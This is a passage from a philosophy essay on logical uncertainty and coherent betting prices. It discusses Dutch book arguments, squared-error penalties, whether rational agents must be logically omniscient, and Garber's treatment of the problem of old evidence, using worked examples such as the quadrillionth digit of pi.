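The philosopher Alan Hájek raises a different objection. A bettor with prices of 0.60 and 0.50 is also sure to gain if somebody buys both tickets from her, so it is unclear why the sure loss should matter more to her than the sure gain. Hájek's answer is that people accept bets that favour them as well as bets they consider fair. A coherent bettor who values the tickets at 0.55 and 0.45 would sell them for 0.60 and 0.50 and make the same gain, but she would never buy them at those prices.

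Logical uncertainty is a more serious problem for this assumption, because the bettor may know that a sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction without knowing which. Suppose that the student is 80 per cent confident of Peirce's Law and has to post a price for an opponent who knows the answer. If she posts 0.80, she expects to lose 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32. If she posts 1, she expects to lose only 0.20, so her best price is not her degree of belief. The same would be true of the coin if she had to bet against the friend who peeked, but she could insist on an opponent who hasn't looked.

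In 1937, de Finetti thought it obvious that bets reveal a person's probabilities. He was less sure later and preferred a method without an opponent. The person names a number x for a sentence θ and pays a penalty of (x − v(θ))². If her confidence in θ is c, the penalty she expects is

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

This is smallest when x = c. The student expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 0.80 and 0.20 if she reports 1, so she now does best by reporting honestly.

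De Finetti also uses the penalty in a second argument for the rules of probability. Suppose again that a person assigns 0.60 to p and 0.50 to ¬p, and that we add up her penalties on the two.

| Numbers for p and ¬p | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

She does better with the second pair in both cases. The pair is the nearest point b from the proof above, and b always works. For any valuation v,

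|v − a|² = |v − b|² + |b − a|² + 2(v − b) · (b − a)

The last term is never negative, so moving from a to b lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance between them. If a is a weighted average of valuations, no other point has a lower penalty under every valuation. This is because any other point has a higher average penalty than a, using the same weights, so its penalty must be higher than a's under at least one valuation.

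Steeger interprets the penalty as distance from the truth, so the argument is about accuracy rather than money. He admits that measuring accuracy by squared distance is a substantive assumption, though a common one in statistics.

The penalty is a good answer to worries about opponents and stakes, but like the bets, it depends on which valuations count. The student's 0.80 has a penalty of 0.04 under all four valuations of Peirce's Law, while 1 has none. For the digit, 0.50 has a penalty of 0.25 under both valuations of O, and any other number does worse under one of them. But if arithmetic removes one of the valuations, the number that matches the digit's actual parity has no penalty under the one that remains, and 0.50 is less accurate.

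### Who settles the bets?

Hosni and Landes remark that de Finetti assumed "(tacitly!)" that classical logic settles the bets. They explain that he was content with ordinary set theory as his logic of events and had no alternative available in the late 1920s. This explanation is a little hard to reconcile with his 1928 typescript, which uses a three-valued logic, although the bets there also depended on ordinary true-or-false events.

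A total valuation settles every bet, but in mathematics there may be bets that people can never settle. A long enough calculation will settle a bet on the quadrillionth digit of π. No finite stretch of digits can settle a bet that all ten digits occur equally often in *e*, and if there is also no proof or refutation, that bet will never be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "sure loss" is only a loss if people place the bets and somebody settles them. A bettor with incoherent prices for such conjectures might therefore never lose any money.

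Many defenders of the argument answer that the loss merely illustrates a fault in the bettor's opinions. Tickets on p and ¬p are together worth one euro, but she values them at 1.10. That is a mistake even if nobody ever finds out whether p is true. Similarly, on Steeger's interpretation, her numbers can be inaccurate even if nobody can measure by how much.

Both answers are good if the conjecture has a truth value that nobody knows. De Finetti could not easily assume this, given his 1931 convention about which propositions are objective. Another response is to change how tickets pay. The logician Jeff Paris showed that a version of the theorem holds for many other kinds of truth value, and that coherent prices are again the weighted averages.

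### Who draws up the list?

Listing the valuations in advance is easy for the coin, but for a hard piece of logic or mathematics, it may be the problem the bettor cannot solve. A truth table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows, and Mundici notes that checking prices for coherence is in general as hard as finding out whether a formula is true in at least one row.

Philosophers have tried to settle which bets count as Dutch books by asking what makes a loss "sure". One proposal is that the loss must not depend on contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. Without some such restriction, anyone less than fully confident of a known fact, such as that a coin landed heads, would face a sure loss. The digits of π could not have been otherwise, so under this proposal the ticket at 0.50 is a Dutch book. So is a bet against "nothing is both red and green all over", even though that sentence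 is not a tautology.

Another proposal counts a loss as sure only if someone can foresee it. The bettor cannot foresee her loss on the digit, and the student cannot foresee hers on Peirce's Law until she fills in the last two rows. Both can therefore keep their prices, but coherent prices then no longer have to obey the rules of probability. Someone could even price p at 0.60 and ¬p at 0.50 and still be coherent, as long as she had not noticed that one sentence negates the other. It is also unclear whether she or her opponent must be able to foresee the loss.

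Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, proposes that a person is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. This follows a standard definition of logical inconsistency, and it may well make the bettor coherent. A probability of 0.50 for "the quadrillionth digit of π is odd" is coherent if the words of arithmetic can be reinterpreted, since the sentence is then true on some interpretations and false on others, but it is incoherent if their meaning is fixed. The proposal doesn't help the student in either case, because Peirce's Law is true however p and q are interpreted.

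The opponent can need more than the bettor's prices to make a Dutch book, though a defender of de Finetti might deny this. The prices are nearly enough for p and ¬p, where he need only recognise a negation. But he cannot tell from a price of 0.80 for Peirce's Law whether to buy or sell until he fills in the table too. For the digit of π, he has to do the long calculation that the bettor has not done. He wins by knowing more mathematics than she does, much as the friend who peeked would win by knowing more about the coin. Ian Hacking later suggested letting the list depend on what the bettor knows, so that odd and even could both stay on it until she had ruled one out.

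## Whether rational people must be certain of every logical truth

The bettor could protect herself against an opponent who knows more mathematics by computing the digit before she names a price. In "Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability" (1967), the American statistician Leonard Savage objected that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than she could win. He thought that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". Savage's remark is the starting point of *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), a conference talk about possible replies.

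Let O be the claim that the quadrillionth digit of π is odd, and suppose someone offers a person the choice of buying or selling, for fifty cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if O is true. If she knew the digit, she would be sure to gain fifty cents. But the record computation of π stopped far short of that digit, so finding it would cost her far more than she could gain.

The theory can account for the resources that computing takes only if she can be uncertain about the digit. She should compute it only if the expected gain outweighs the resources used, and that gain depends on her uncertainty. At a probability of 0.50, knowing the digit is worth fifty cents to her. If coherence requires her probability to be 0 or 1, whichever is correct, she has nothing to learn and the computation is worth nothing. The theory would then imply that she should not compute the digit, even if the ticket paid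 a million euros.

Savage's example suggests a more general argument:

1. Coherence requires a person to be certain of every theorem.
2. No person or machine can be certain of every theorem.
3. A norm that nobody can meet does not bind anybody.
4. Therefore, coherence does not bind anybody.

Premise 1 follows from the axioms of probability, although it matters whether "theorem" covers only logic or arithmetic as well.

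### Can anybody comply?

For human beings, premise 2 looks obvious. Even Smithies (2015), who defends omniscience in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, accepts it. There are infinitely many logical truths, with no limit on their length, so some are too complicated for any finite creature to grasp. Requiring certainty only about the sentences a person can grasp doesn't help much. The student who has filled in half of her truth table understands Peirce's Law but does not yet know that it is a tautology.

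For machines, the premise is more interesting, and three results bear on it.

Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the propositional language, is undecidable. No algorithm can take any first-order sentence and always report correctly, after finitely many steps, whether it is a logical truth. But a machine that lists every possible proof in turn will eventually print each logical truth, so Smithies is mistaken, for first-order logic, to infer that no algorithm could generate them all. If a sentence is not a logical truth, the machine may run forever without settling the question.

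Propositional logic is decidable, because a truth table settles any sentence, but the table may be enormous. With 100 variables it has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and a computer checking a trillion rows a second would need about 40 billion years. Much quicker methods exist for many formulas, but recognising tautologies in general is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof, such as a single row in which the formula is false. It is complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for recognising all tautologies exists.

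The third result, proved by Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou in 1988, is that deciding whether a list of prices for sentences is coherent is NP-complete. This problem is called probabilistic satisfiability. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. If n prices are coherent, some weighted average of at most n + 1 valuations matches them, and those valuations and their weights are the proof. Finding them can be as hard as any problem in NP, because a price of 1 for a single sentence is coherent only if some row of its truth table makes it true.

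These results concern methods that have to work for every input, so they don't show that any particular sentence is hard. The truth table for Peirce's Law, for example, has only four rows. Church's theorem also doesn't apply to the quadrillionth digit of π, which a machine can compute. Applying the results to people requires assuming that people cannot outperform algorithms, which is plausible but not part of the mathematics.

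The results do not rule out being certain of every logical truth. Suppose a person picks one row of the truth table, say the one in which H is true and O is false, and gives every sentence its value in that row. Her probabilities are coherent, and she is certain of every tautology without having to look at more than one row. But she is also certain that the covered coin shows heads. The same method works in first-order logic. A machine can easily compute which sentences are true in a world that contains a single object, where "every" and "some" are equivalent. These sentences include every logical truth, so a machine that assigns probability 1 to all of them assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, but also to the claim that only one thing exists.

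The difficulty is being certain of the logical truths while remaining uncertain about other things. By Church's theorem, no machine can compute probabilities that equal 1 for all first-order logical truths and for nothing else.

No machine can compute coherent probabilities for all arithmetical sentences while giving 1 to everything the Peano axioms prove. Suppose one could. We could then go through the sentences in order and, from each sentence and its negation, keep one that has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. The machine's probabilities would always let us find one. The resulting list would be consistent, contain every theorem, and settle every arithmetical sentence. Barkley Rosser, building on Gödel's work, proved in 1936 that no algorithm can produce such a list.

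### An ideal that nobody reaches

Defenders of omniscience can accept all of this and reject premise 3. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Smithies points out that they may be unable to give up the belief, but that it is still irrational. If a standard of rationality can apply to one person who can't meet it, he sees no reason why it couldn't apply to all of us.

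Smithies distinguishes two senses of "ought". In the "thin" sense, a person ought to do whatever a standard requires, even if she is unable to, as a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air. People ought to be logically omniscient in this sense, but it does not follow that they can be. Smithies quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who says that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort." In the "thick" sense, a person ought to do only what others could fairly blame her for not doing. "Ought" does imply "can" in this sense, so nobody ought to be logically omniscient.

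This is a good answer to the argument, but it shows only that logical omniscience could be an ideal, not that it is one. Richard Foley objected that people can also come more or less close to knowing every empirical fact, yet nobody thinks the bettor is less than perfectly rational because she can't see through her friend's hand. We would need a reason to treat ignorance of logic differently.

Christensen answers by comparing two people, Kelly and Cherry. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that eliminating mistakes like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to a logically omniscient thinker. Giving Cherry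 the information she lacks would not improve her reasoning.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, explains why requiring people to accept simple consequences seems to require them to accept all consequences. In first-order logic, every consequence can be reached from its premises by a series of simple steps. If a rational person must take every simple step, a perfectly rational person must accept every consequence. Dogramaci denies that she must take every step. He borrows a principle from Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with useless conclusions, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". On this view, a person has to accept a simple or recognised consequence of what she knows only if she is, or ought to be, interested in it. Kelly meets this condition because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger.

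Christensen also compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which even Garry Kasparov cannot play. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make a move, while a thinker does not have to form an opinion.

The replies about clutter and chess do not help the bettor, because she is interested in the digit and has to name a price. She can still appeal to the words "simple or recognised", since the parity of the quadrillionth digit is neither. A defender of omniscience will say that she could work it out in simple steps, and that she ought to take each step if it helps settle a bet she cares about. But until she does the calculation, she has only a general method and a very large number of steps to carry out, and failing to finish them looks more like a lack of time than like Kelly's mistake.

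Dogramaci thinks that people who talk about an "ideal" thinker often confuse a simplified thinker with a perfectly rational one. Philosophers can ignore the limits of memory and speed to make their work easier, as physicists ignore friction. But if an ideal thinker is someone who obeys every norm of rationality perfectly, she need not be fast, because "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. Dogramaci admits that he has no further argument for this and is appealing to our understanding of the concept. Cherniak (1981) had already argued in *Minimal Rationality* that a creature can have beliefs and desires without being perfect at deduction, so a thinker need not be logically omniscient.

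The argument from accuracy, which favours certainty in every tautology, does not settle the matter either. Dogramaci accepts the mathematics but distinguishes accuracy from rationality. For example, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, being certain of it would have been perfectly accurate but unreasonable.

### Coming closer to the ideal

If coherence is an ideal, people who can't reach it should still have some reason to come closer. The philosopher Julia Staffel measures how far a person's probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones. She argues that, on suitable measures, the person does better by moving straight towards those coherent probabilities, even without reaching them.

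In the earlier example, the person gave 0.60 to p and 0.50 to ¬p, and the nearest coherent pair was 0.55 and 0.45. Moving only halfway to that pair would give 0.575 and 0.475.

| Numbers for p and ¬p | Sure loss on one ticket of each | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41000 | 0.61000 |
| 0.575 and 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.40625 | 0.60625 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.40500 | 0.60500 |

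The third strategy in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* keeps de Finetti's betting game but measures how incoherent a bettor is by how much she is sure to lose relative to the size of the bets. Someone who sells a ticket on a tautology at 0.80 loses twenty cents for every euro at stake. At 0.90 she loses ten, so she is less incoherent.

A person can easily see how to adjust her probabilities for p and ¬p to make them coherent, but she often cannot see this when she is uncertain about logic. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that he can do no better than chance at telling them apart. If he gives each sentence a probability of 0.50, he should reasonably leave it there, even though the only coherent probabilities are 1 for the theorems and 0 for their negations, and he would come closer to coherence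 by raising the former and lowering the latter. His total penalty at 0.50 is 100 × 0.25 = 25. If he instead guessed at random, giving 0.90 to the sentences he picked as theorems and 0.10 to the rest, he could expect half his guesses to be wrong and a total penalty of 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 41.

Smithies concludes that people approach the ideal by reasoning better, not by having probabilities closer to the ideal ones. He counts reasoning about logic as better when it comes from habits of thought that lead more reliably to logical truths and away from falsehoods. This is more plausible than a simple measure of distance, but it gives up much of what made the approximation attractive. We can measure distance from the probabilities alone, but to judge someone's reasoning we also have to know how they arrived at those probabilities.

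### A proof checked once

Suppose the logic student has now written a proof of a theorem T. It runs to 100 lines, she has checked it carefully once, and it is correct. She is 99.9 per cent sure that she checked any given line correctly. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she made none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and she gives T a probability of 0.9. (T might be true even if the proof were flawed, which would raise the figure a little.) If a second reading would catch three out of four mistakes and she finds none, her confidence in the proof should rise to about 0.97.

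Coherence requires her to give T a probability of 1 throughout. Most people would call 0.9 sensible and certainty rash. Christensen gives the example of a proof he has checked several times. He is extremely confident that it is right, but he would not bet his house against a nickel on it. For a $300,000 house, the bet is favourable only if the chance that the proof is wrong is less than about one in six million.

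Smithies agrees that people should refuse this bet by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, but he thinks they should accept it by ideal standards. In his view, the student is justified in being certain of T because it is a logical truth, even if she has no proof. But she cannot make proper use of this justification, because the checking habits that led her to accept T would also lead her to accept some flawed proofs. So 0.9 may be the best she can do, although an ideal thinker would do better.

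The harder challenge is that even an ideal thinker might have to doubt T. In another of Christensen's examples, a man proves a theorem after having coffee with a friend. A trusted colleague then tells him that the friend has been drugging people's coffee, and that the drug causes reasoning errors in 99 per cent of those who take it, without their noticing. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper imagines that Dr. Smart, a logician who never makes mistakes, is given a similar drug. Her proof is correct, but she has no independent reason to think herself immune. If she stayed certain of her theorem, she would be assuming without grounds that the evidence about the drug was misleading, which seems dogmatic. A perfect reasoner need not know that she reasons perfectly, since that is an empirical matter. Skipper concludes that even ideal rationality does not require logical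 omniscience.

Smithies answers that an ideal thinker would doubt that she had reasoned well but remain certain of the theorem. The student could likewise give 0.905 to "I checked every line correctly" and 1 to T. These probabilities are coherent because the first statement is about the student rather than about logic.

Skipper finds the combination irrational. Dr. Smart would have to think that she had probably made a mistake and reached a true conclusion by luck. Over many proofs, such luck would be incredible. If flawed proofs lead to true conclusions half the time, for example, the chance of twenty true conclusions in a row is about one in a million. She could avoid believing in this coincidence by concluding that the drug had not affected her, but then she would be using her proofs to dismiss good evidence that they may be unreliable.

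Skipper also objects that, on Smithies's view, people have a justification they cannot use. A baseball fan might have good evidence that his team will win but believe it out of wishful thinking. He could in principle base his belief on the evidence instead. But when an ordinary logician learns about the drug, her evidence prevents her from being justifiably certain, even if she reasoned without fault. Skipper allows that there may be exceptions to the rule that people can in principle use the justification they have. The luck objection is probably stronger.

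Christensen answers that ideals can conflict. A person's opinions should respect logic, fit her evidence, and agree with her view of how reliable she is. Dr. Smart cannot do all three, so she falls short of some ideal whatever she does. Skipper replies that we also know she should give up her certainty about logic, which this answer leaves out. If Christensen adds it, his view is hard to distinguish from the view that rationality does not require omniscience.

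Michael Titelbaum, by contrast, denies that such evidence should change the opinion of someone who has reasoned correctly. His premise is that nobody can rationally hold an opinion she considers irrational. If the proof made it rational for Dr. Smart to be certain, and the news about the drug made it rational for her to think certainty irrational, she could rationally do both, contrary to the premise. Titelbaum concludes that evidence can never make it rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. His view is consistent, but it implies that Dr. Smart should ignore the news about the drug, which many people will take as a reason to doubt the premise.

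Skipper ends his paper by suggesting that logic may restrict how people reason without restricting which opinions they may hold at a given moment. Dogramaci had already proposed rules of this kind, building on Hacking's idea that people need only respect the logical facts they know. Under one rule, a person who is considering a statement, and whose evidence puts her in a position to know it, must raise her probability for it to 1 on the basis of that evidence. Under another, if she can know that p and not-q are not both true, and is less confident of q than of p, she must raise her probability for q or lower her probability for p.

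Under these rules, the bettor may keep her credence of fifty per cent about the digit, because Dogramaci assumes that nobody can know a remote consequence without a proof. If one careful check of a correct proof puts the student in a position to know T, however, she must be certain of it, and Christensen's bet looks as good to her as to Smithies's ideal thinker. If one check is not enough, she may keep her credence of 0.9, but Dogramaci does not say how many checks she would need.

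## Classical valuations over what a person takes to be possible

The bettor can also keep her price of fifty cents by changing which valuations count, while keeping the truth tables and de Finetti's definition of coherence. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking started from Savage's remark about a remote digit of π and proposed that the list of valuations should contain whatever is possible for the bettor. A state of affairs is personally possible for her if she has not ruled it out, even if logic does.

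Pettigrew defends this choice by arguing that picking an option is irrational only if the person could see from her own position that another was better, and from there she can consider only the cases she has not ruled out. If only the actual world counted, a bettor would be irrational whenever she bought a ticket on heads and the coin landed tails, though she was only unlucky. If every case that could really have come about counted, it would be irrational to pay even a little for a ticket on the activist Stokely Carmichael having been a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and Kwame Ture not having been one. Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so the ticket loses in every such case, but buying it might be sensible for someone who has never heard of the change of name.

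Hacking came to identify these cases with those consistent with what a person knows. Pettigrew does not want the theory to depend on an account of knowledge, so he accepts anything that eliminates a case, such as seeing a goat, hearing a rugby result or finishing a proof.

### Ten tickets on one digit

Let D₀, D₁, …, D₉ be the ten sentences "the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is 0", "… is 1", and so on up to 9. The truth tables allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valuations of ten variables. The bettor knows that the digit has exactly one value, so she crosses out every valuation except the ten that make exactly one sentence true. She has not calculated the digit, so she has no reason to cross out any of those ten.

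She prices each ticket at 0.10. Each sentence is true under one of the ten valuations, so her prices are the average of the valuations with equal weights, and de Finetti's theorem makes them coherent. We can also check this directly. If her opponent chooses the stakes s₀, …, s₉ and the digit turns out to be k, her balance is

0.10 × (s₀ + … + s₉) − sₖ

The balances for the ten possible values of k add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative. The digit is odd if D₁, D₃, D₅, D₇ or D₉ is true, so the price of O is still 0.50.

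Suppose a friend with a larger computer tells her that the digit is odd. She updates by conditioning, exactly as she would if someone had drawn one of ten numbered balls from an urn:

P(D₇ given O) = P(D₇ ∧ O) / P(O) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

If the friend adds that the digit is 7, the price of D₇ rises to 1 and the others fall to 0. The same happens if she calculates the digit herself.

Now suppose she had to cross out every valuation that conflicts with the axioms of arithmetic. The digit can be derived from the axioms, so she would cross out nine of the ten valuations. If the digit is 7, her opponent can buy the ticket on D₇ from her for 0.10 and sell her the other nine for 0.90. She then has to pay him a euro, her own nine tickets are worthless, and she has lost 1.80 euros. On Hacking's proposal she need not cross out the nine valuations, because although she accepts the axioms, she has not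 derived the digit from them. This gives de Finetti the broader notion of possibility that his 1974 preface needed, without changing his theorem.

### Is the digit any stranger than the coin?

If the digit behaves like a ball in an urn, logical uncertainty may not need a special theory. People sometimes argue for this on online forums by applying a well-known puzzle about the digit to the coin. Someone who gives 50 per cent to each parity of the digit gives a positive probability to a logical falsehood. Everything follows from a logical falsehood, including that she will win a billion dollars, so the bet appears to be worth at least half a billion. But one of "heads" and "tails" is also false, and nobody thinks a bet on the covered coin is worth half a billion.

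The parallel is not exact. If the coin shows heads, "tails" is false but not contradictory, and nothing about a billion dollars follows from it. The wrong parity, combined with the axioms of arithmetic, implies everything. The bettor avoids this problem because her ten valuations do not include those axioms. She treats D₃ as a propositional letter, and if a valuation makes it true, her ticket on D₃ pays only one euro.

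Critics answer that there is a consistent world in which the coin landed the other way, but none in which π has a different digit. Defenders reply that nobody who bets on a coin describes such a world in detail, down to the movement of the air. They say the bettor needs only a list of possible outcomes to bet on the coin, and has such a list for the digit too.

This is a fair reply for a single digit, but it is less convincing when she wants to know how probable some conjecture about prime numbers is if the digit is 3. She knows enough physics to see that a coin toss and tomorrow's weather have almost no bearing on each other. But if the digit is really 7, she can't use arithmetic to work out what else would be true if it were 3. She can treat the digit and the conjecture as independent and multiply their probabilities, but she can't tell from her list of valuations whether she should.

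She also learns about the coin and the digit differently. She can't learn anything new about the coin by thinking, so she can decide what her evidence supports before she collects more. But she collects evidence about the digit by thinking, so her list of possibilities may shrink while she is still working out what to do with it.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Ignorance of logic also creates a problem for the theory of scientific evidence. Albert Einstein argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence* that the usual probabilistic account of evidence can't explain how a fact already known could support the theory. On that account, E supports a hypothesis H if P(H given E) is greater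 than P(H). When E is already certain, P(H ∧ E) equals P(H) and P(E) equals 1, so P(H given E) equals P(H) and E doesn't support any hypothesis.

One response is that E would have raised people's confidence in H if they had not already known E. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), is willing to accept some version of this as an account of why the shift still counts as evidence today. But Einstein's confidence actually rose, and Garber thinks this was because Einstein learned that his theory implied the shift. A scientist who had designed a theory to produce E would gain no confidence from finding that it did. A logically omniscient scientist is always in that position, because she sees everything a theory implies as soon as she thinks of it. So Garber blames the problem on the requirement of logical omniscience. He finds that requirement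 absurd in any case, since not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

I. J. Good had suggested that a person who discovers a proof should adjust her probabilities to fit it. If she finds that H implies E, she would raise P(E given H) to 1 and change her other probabilities as needed. Garber points out that this doesn't help with the Mercury case, because P(E given H) is already 1 if E is certain.

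His own solution begins with the choice of language. Some philosophers imagine a scientific robot with a single language in which it can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. Garber prefers to think of probability theory as a hand-held calculator. The scientist enters only the sentences that matter to her problem, which in this case are H, E and "H implies E", written H ⊢ E. She enters the last of these as one more variable, although she knows that it has an inner structure. He then imposes a single constraint:

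P(H ∧ E ∧ (H ⊢ E)) = P(H ∧ (H ⊢ E))

Three variables have eight valuations. The constraint gives no weight to the one in which H and H ⊢ E are true and E is false, so anyone certain of H, and certain that H implies E, must be certain of E. The scientist is already sure of E, Mercury's shift, so the other three valuations in which E is false also get no weight, which leaves four.

Suppose a person gives H a probability of 0.3. She gives the claim that H implies E a probability of 0.8 given that H is true, and 0.4 given that H is false.

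| H | H ⊢ E | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| true | false | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| false | true | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| false | false | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The probability of H ⊢ E is 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52. When she derives E from H, she conditions on H ⊢ E, and her confidence in H rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46, even though she was already certain of E. If she had found that H does not imply E, her confidence in H would have fallen to 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125.

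H becomes more probable here only because 0.8 is greater than 0.4. Garber admits that he found no illuminating general rule for when a scientist should expect an implication to be likelier if the hypothesis is true. There is an obvious reason to expect this in Mercury's case, since a true theory of gravity that predicts the planet's orbit has to predict the orbit astronomers observe, while a false theory may well predict a different one. But nobody expects a hypothesis in biology, true or false, to imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

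Garber proves that, whatever probabilities short of certainty a person starts with for H and for H ⊢ E, there are infinitely many ways to assign her remaining probabilities so that discovering H ⊢ E raises her confidence in H. He adds in a note that the same method produces cases in which the discovery lowers her confidence or leaves it unchanged. The theorem therefore shows that old evidence can work as he describes. Whether it did so for Einstein is a question for historians, though Glymour suggested in a discussion of Garber's paper that the facts of the case agree with Garber's account.

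Glymour accepted that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but he thought the connection itself was then the interesting part and the probabilities were the least interesting. Garber replied that connections of some kind are easy to find. On Glymour's own theory, almost any data can support almost any hypothesis with a suitably contrived extra assumption, so we still need a way to measure how much a given connection should count.

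### Does the new variable mean "implies"?

Garber reads H ⊢ E as "H implies E", but his constraint allows other readings. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, objects that "H and E" satisfies it too, as Garber had noted. The constraint is even weaker in the Mercury example, because the scientist is certain of E, which makes both sides of the equation equal whatever the third variable stands for. The calculation would be the same if the variable stood for "a respected colleague likes the theory" and she also considered that 80 per cent likely if the theory is true and 40 per cent likely if it is false.

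Van Fraassen asks for another rule, modelled on the way logicians prove an implication by assuming its first part and deriving its second. If E holds whenever H does, across a suitable range of alternatives to the person's present opinions, she should be certain that H implies E. It is hard to say which alternatives are suitable. If they are the opinions she could reach by learning more, E is certain in all of them, because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. She would then have to be certain of H ⊢ E before she had proved anything, and the problem of old evidence would return. If they include the opinions she would have held had nobody known about Mercury's shift, somebody has to work out what those opinions would have been. Van Fraassen thinks this is hopeless, because nineteenth-century science would have had to be very different for astronomers to miss the shift.

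A defender of Garber can reply that H is also only a letter, and that nothing in the calculator makes it mean Einstein's theory. The scientist supplies that meaning when she decides how probable H is, and she supplies the meaning of H ⊢ E when she recognises a derivation as a proof of it. This reply seems right, and it justifies her use of the variable. But it also means that her reasons for choosing 0.8 and 0.4 explain why her confidence rises, and those reasons are not in the formal theory.

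Stricter rules would make the variable behave more like implication. Garber lists several that do not follow from his constraint, for instance that A ⊢ C should be at least as probable as A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C together. He warns that each added rule leaves less freedom to be uncertain. Under the rule in this example, a person who is certain of every implication in a chain of a hundred must also be certain that the first statement implies the last, even if she has never combined them.

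More recent versions of the solution, by Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) and Sprenger (2015), replace implication with explanation, so that the theory need not entail the old evidence. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

### The tautologies that remain

Garber's scientist must still be certain of every tautology in her small language. Garber does not think this amounts to logical omniscience, since the implications that interest scientists usually involve "every" and "some", and often a good deal of mathematics. Oddly, if the truth tables alone show that A implies B, the scientist must be certain of ¬A ∨ B but may doubt A ⊢ B. Garber explains that she is certain that ¬A ∨ B is true but may be uncertain whether it is a logical truth. He would allow a further rule to remove this oddity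 but sees no particular need for one.

Yet the truth tables alone can require a person to be certain of things she has not worked out. A Sudoku puzzle has 81 cells and nine digits, so 729 variables can represent every statement that a given digit is in a given cell. The rules and clues can then be written using only these variables and "not", "and" and "or". A proper puzzle has one solution, so exactly one valuation satisfies all these sentences. Anyone who is certain of the rules and clues must therefore be certain of the digit in every cell, even before she starts solving the puzzle.

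Haim Gaifman dealt with this in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources by restricting which proofs a person has to respect. The person considers a finite set of sentences, and her probabilities only have to fit the implications she could prove using sentences from that set. The bettor's set might contain D₀ to D₉ and a definition of π, but not the enormous number of intermediate results needed to calculate the digit. No proof of D₇ fits inside the set, so she may keep her price of 0.10. If she adds the intermediate results, the proof fits and she has to change her price. Unlike a model with bare letters, Gaifman's approach also explains why thinking helps with the digit but not with the coin. Thinking about π adds sentences to the set, and some of them are steps in a proof about the digit, but no sentences added this way would prove how the coin landed.

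The size of the set represents how much the person can manage at once, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. Pettigrew considers his own account better in this respect because it needs no restricted language or maximum proof length.

### Learning by crossing out cases

Pettigrew allows any sentence to be treated at first as a single letter with no logical structure, even one built from others with "not", "and" and "or". Suppose a person has opinions about A, B and C, and has not noticed that C is the disjunction A ∨ B. All eight combinations of true and false are possible for her, including some that break the truth table for "or". Any three prices between 0 and 1 are then coherent, even if the price of C is lower than the price of A.

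When a person learns that C is A ∨ B, she rules out four of the eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C. Her price for C must then be at least as high as her price for each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of those two prices. If she also learns that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain and her price for C must equal the sum. Each rule of probability starts to apply to her when she learns the logical fact behind it, a result that Pettigrew credits to Hacking.

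She cannot always learn such facts by ordinary conditioning. Unlike the bettor, who had a price for D₇ before she learned it was true, this person had no price for "C is the disjunction of A and B". Pettigrew therefore uses a more general rule, which he calls superconditioning. It requires that some assignment of weights to the possible cases reproduce her old probabilities. She then removes the cases she has ruled out and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1.

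In his example, she already knows that C is A ∨ B and gives probabilities of 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to C. She then completes a truth table and finds that A and B are not both true.

| Case | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

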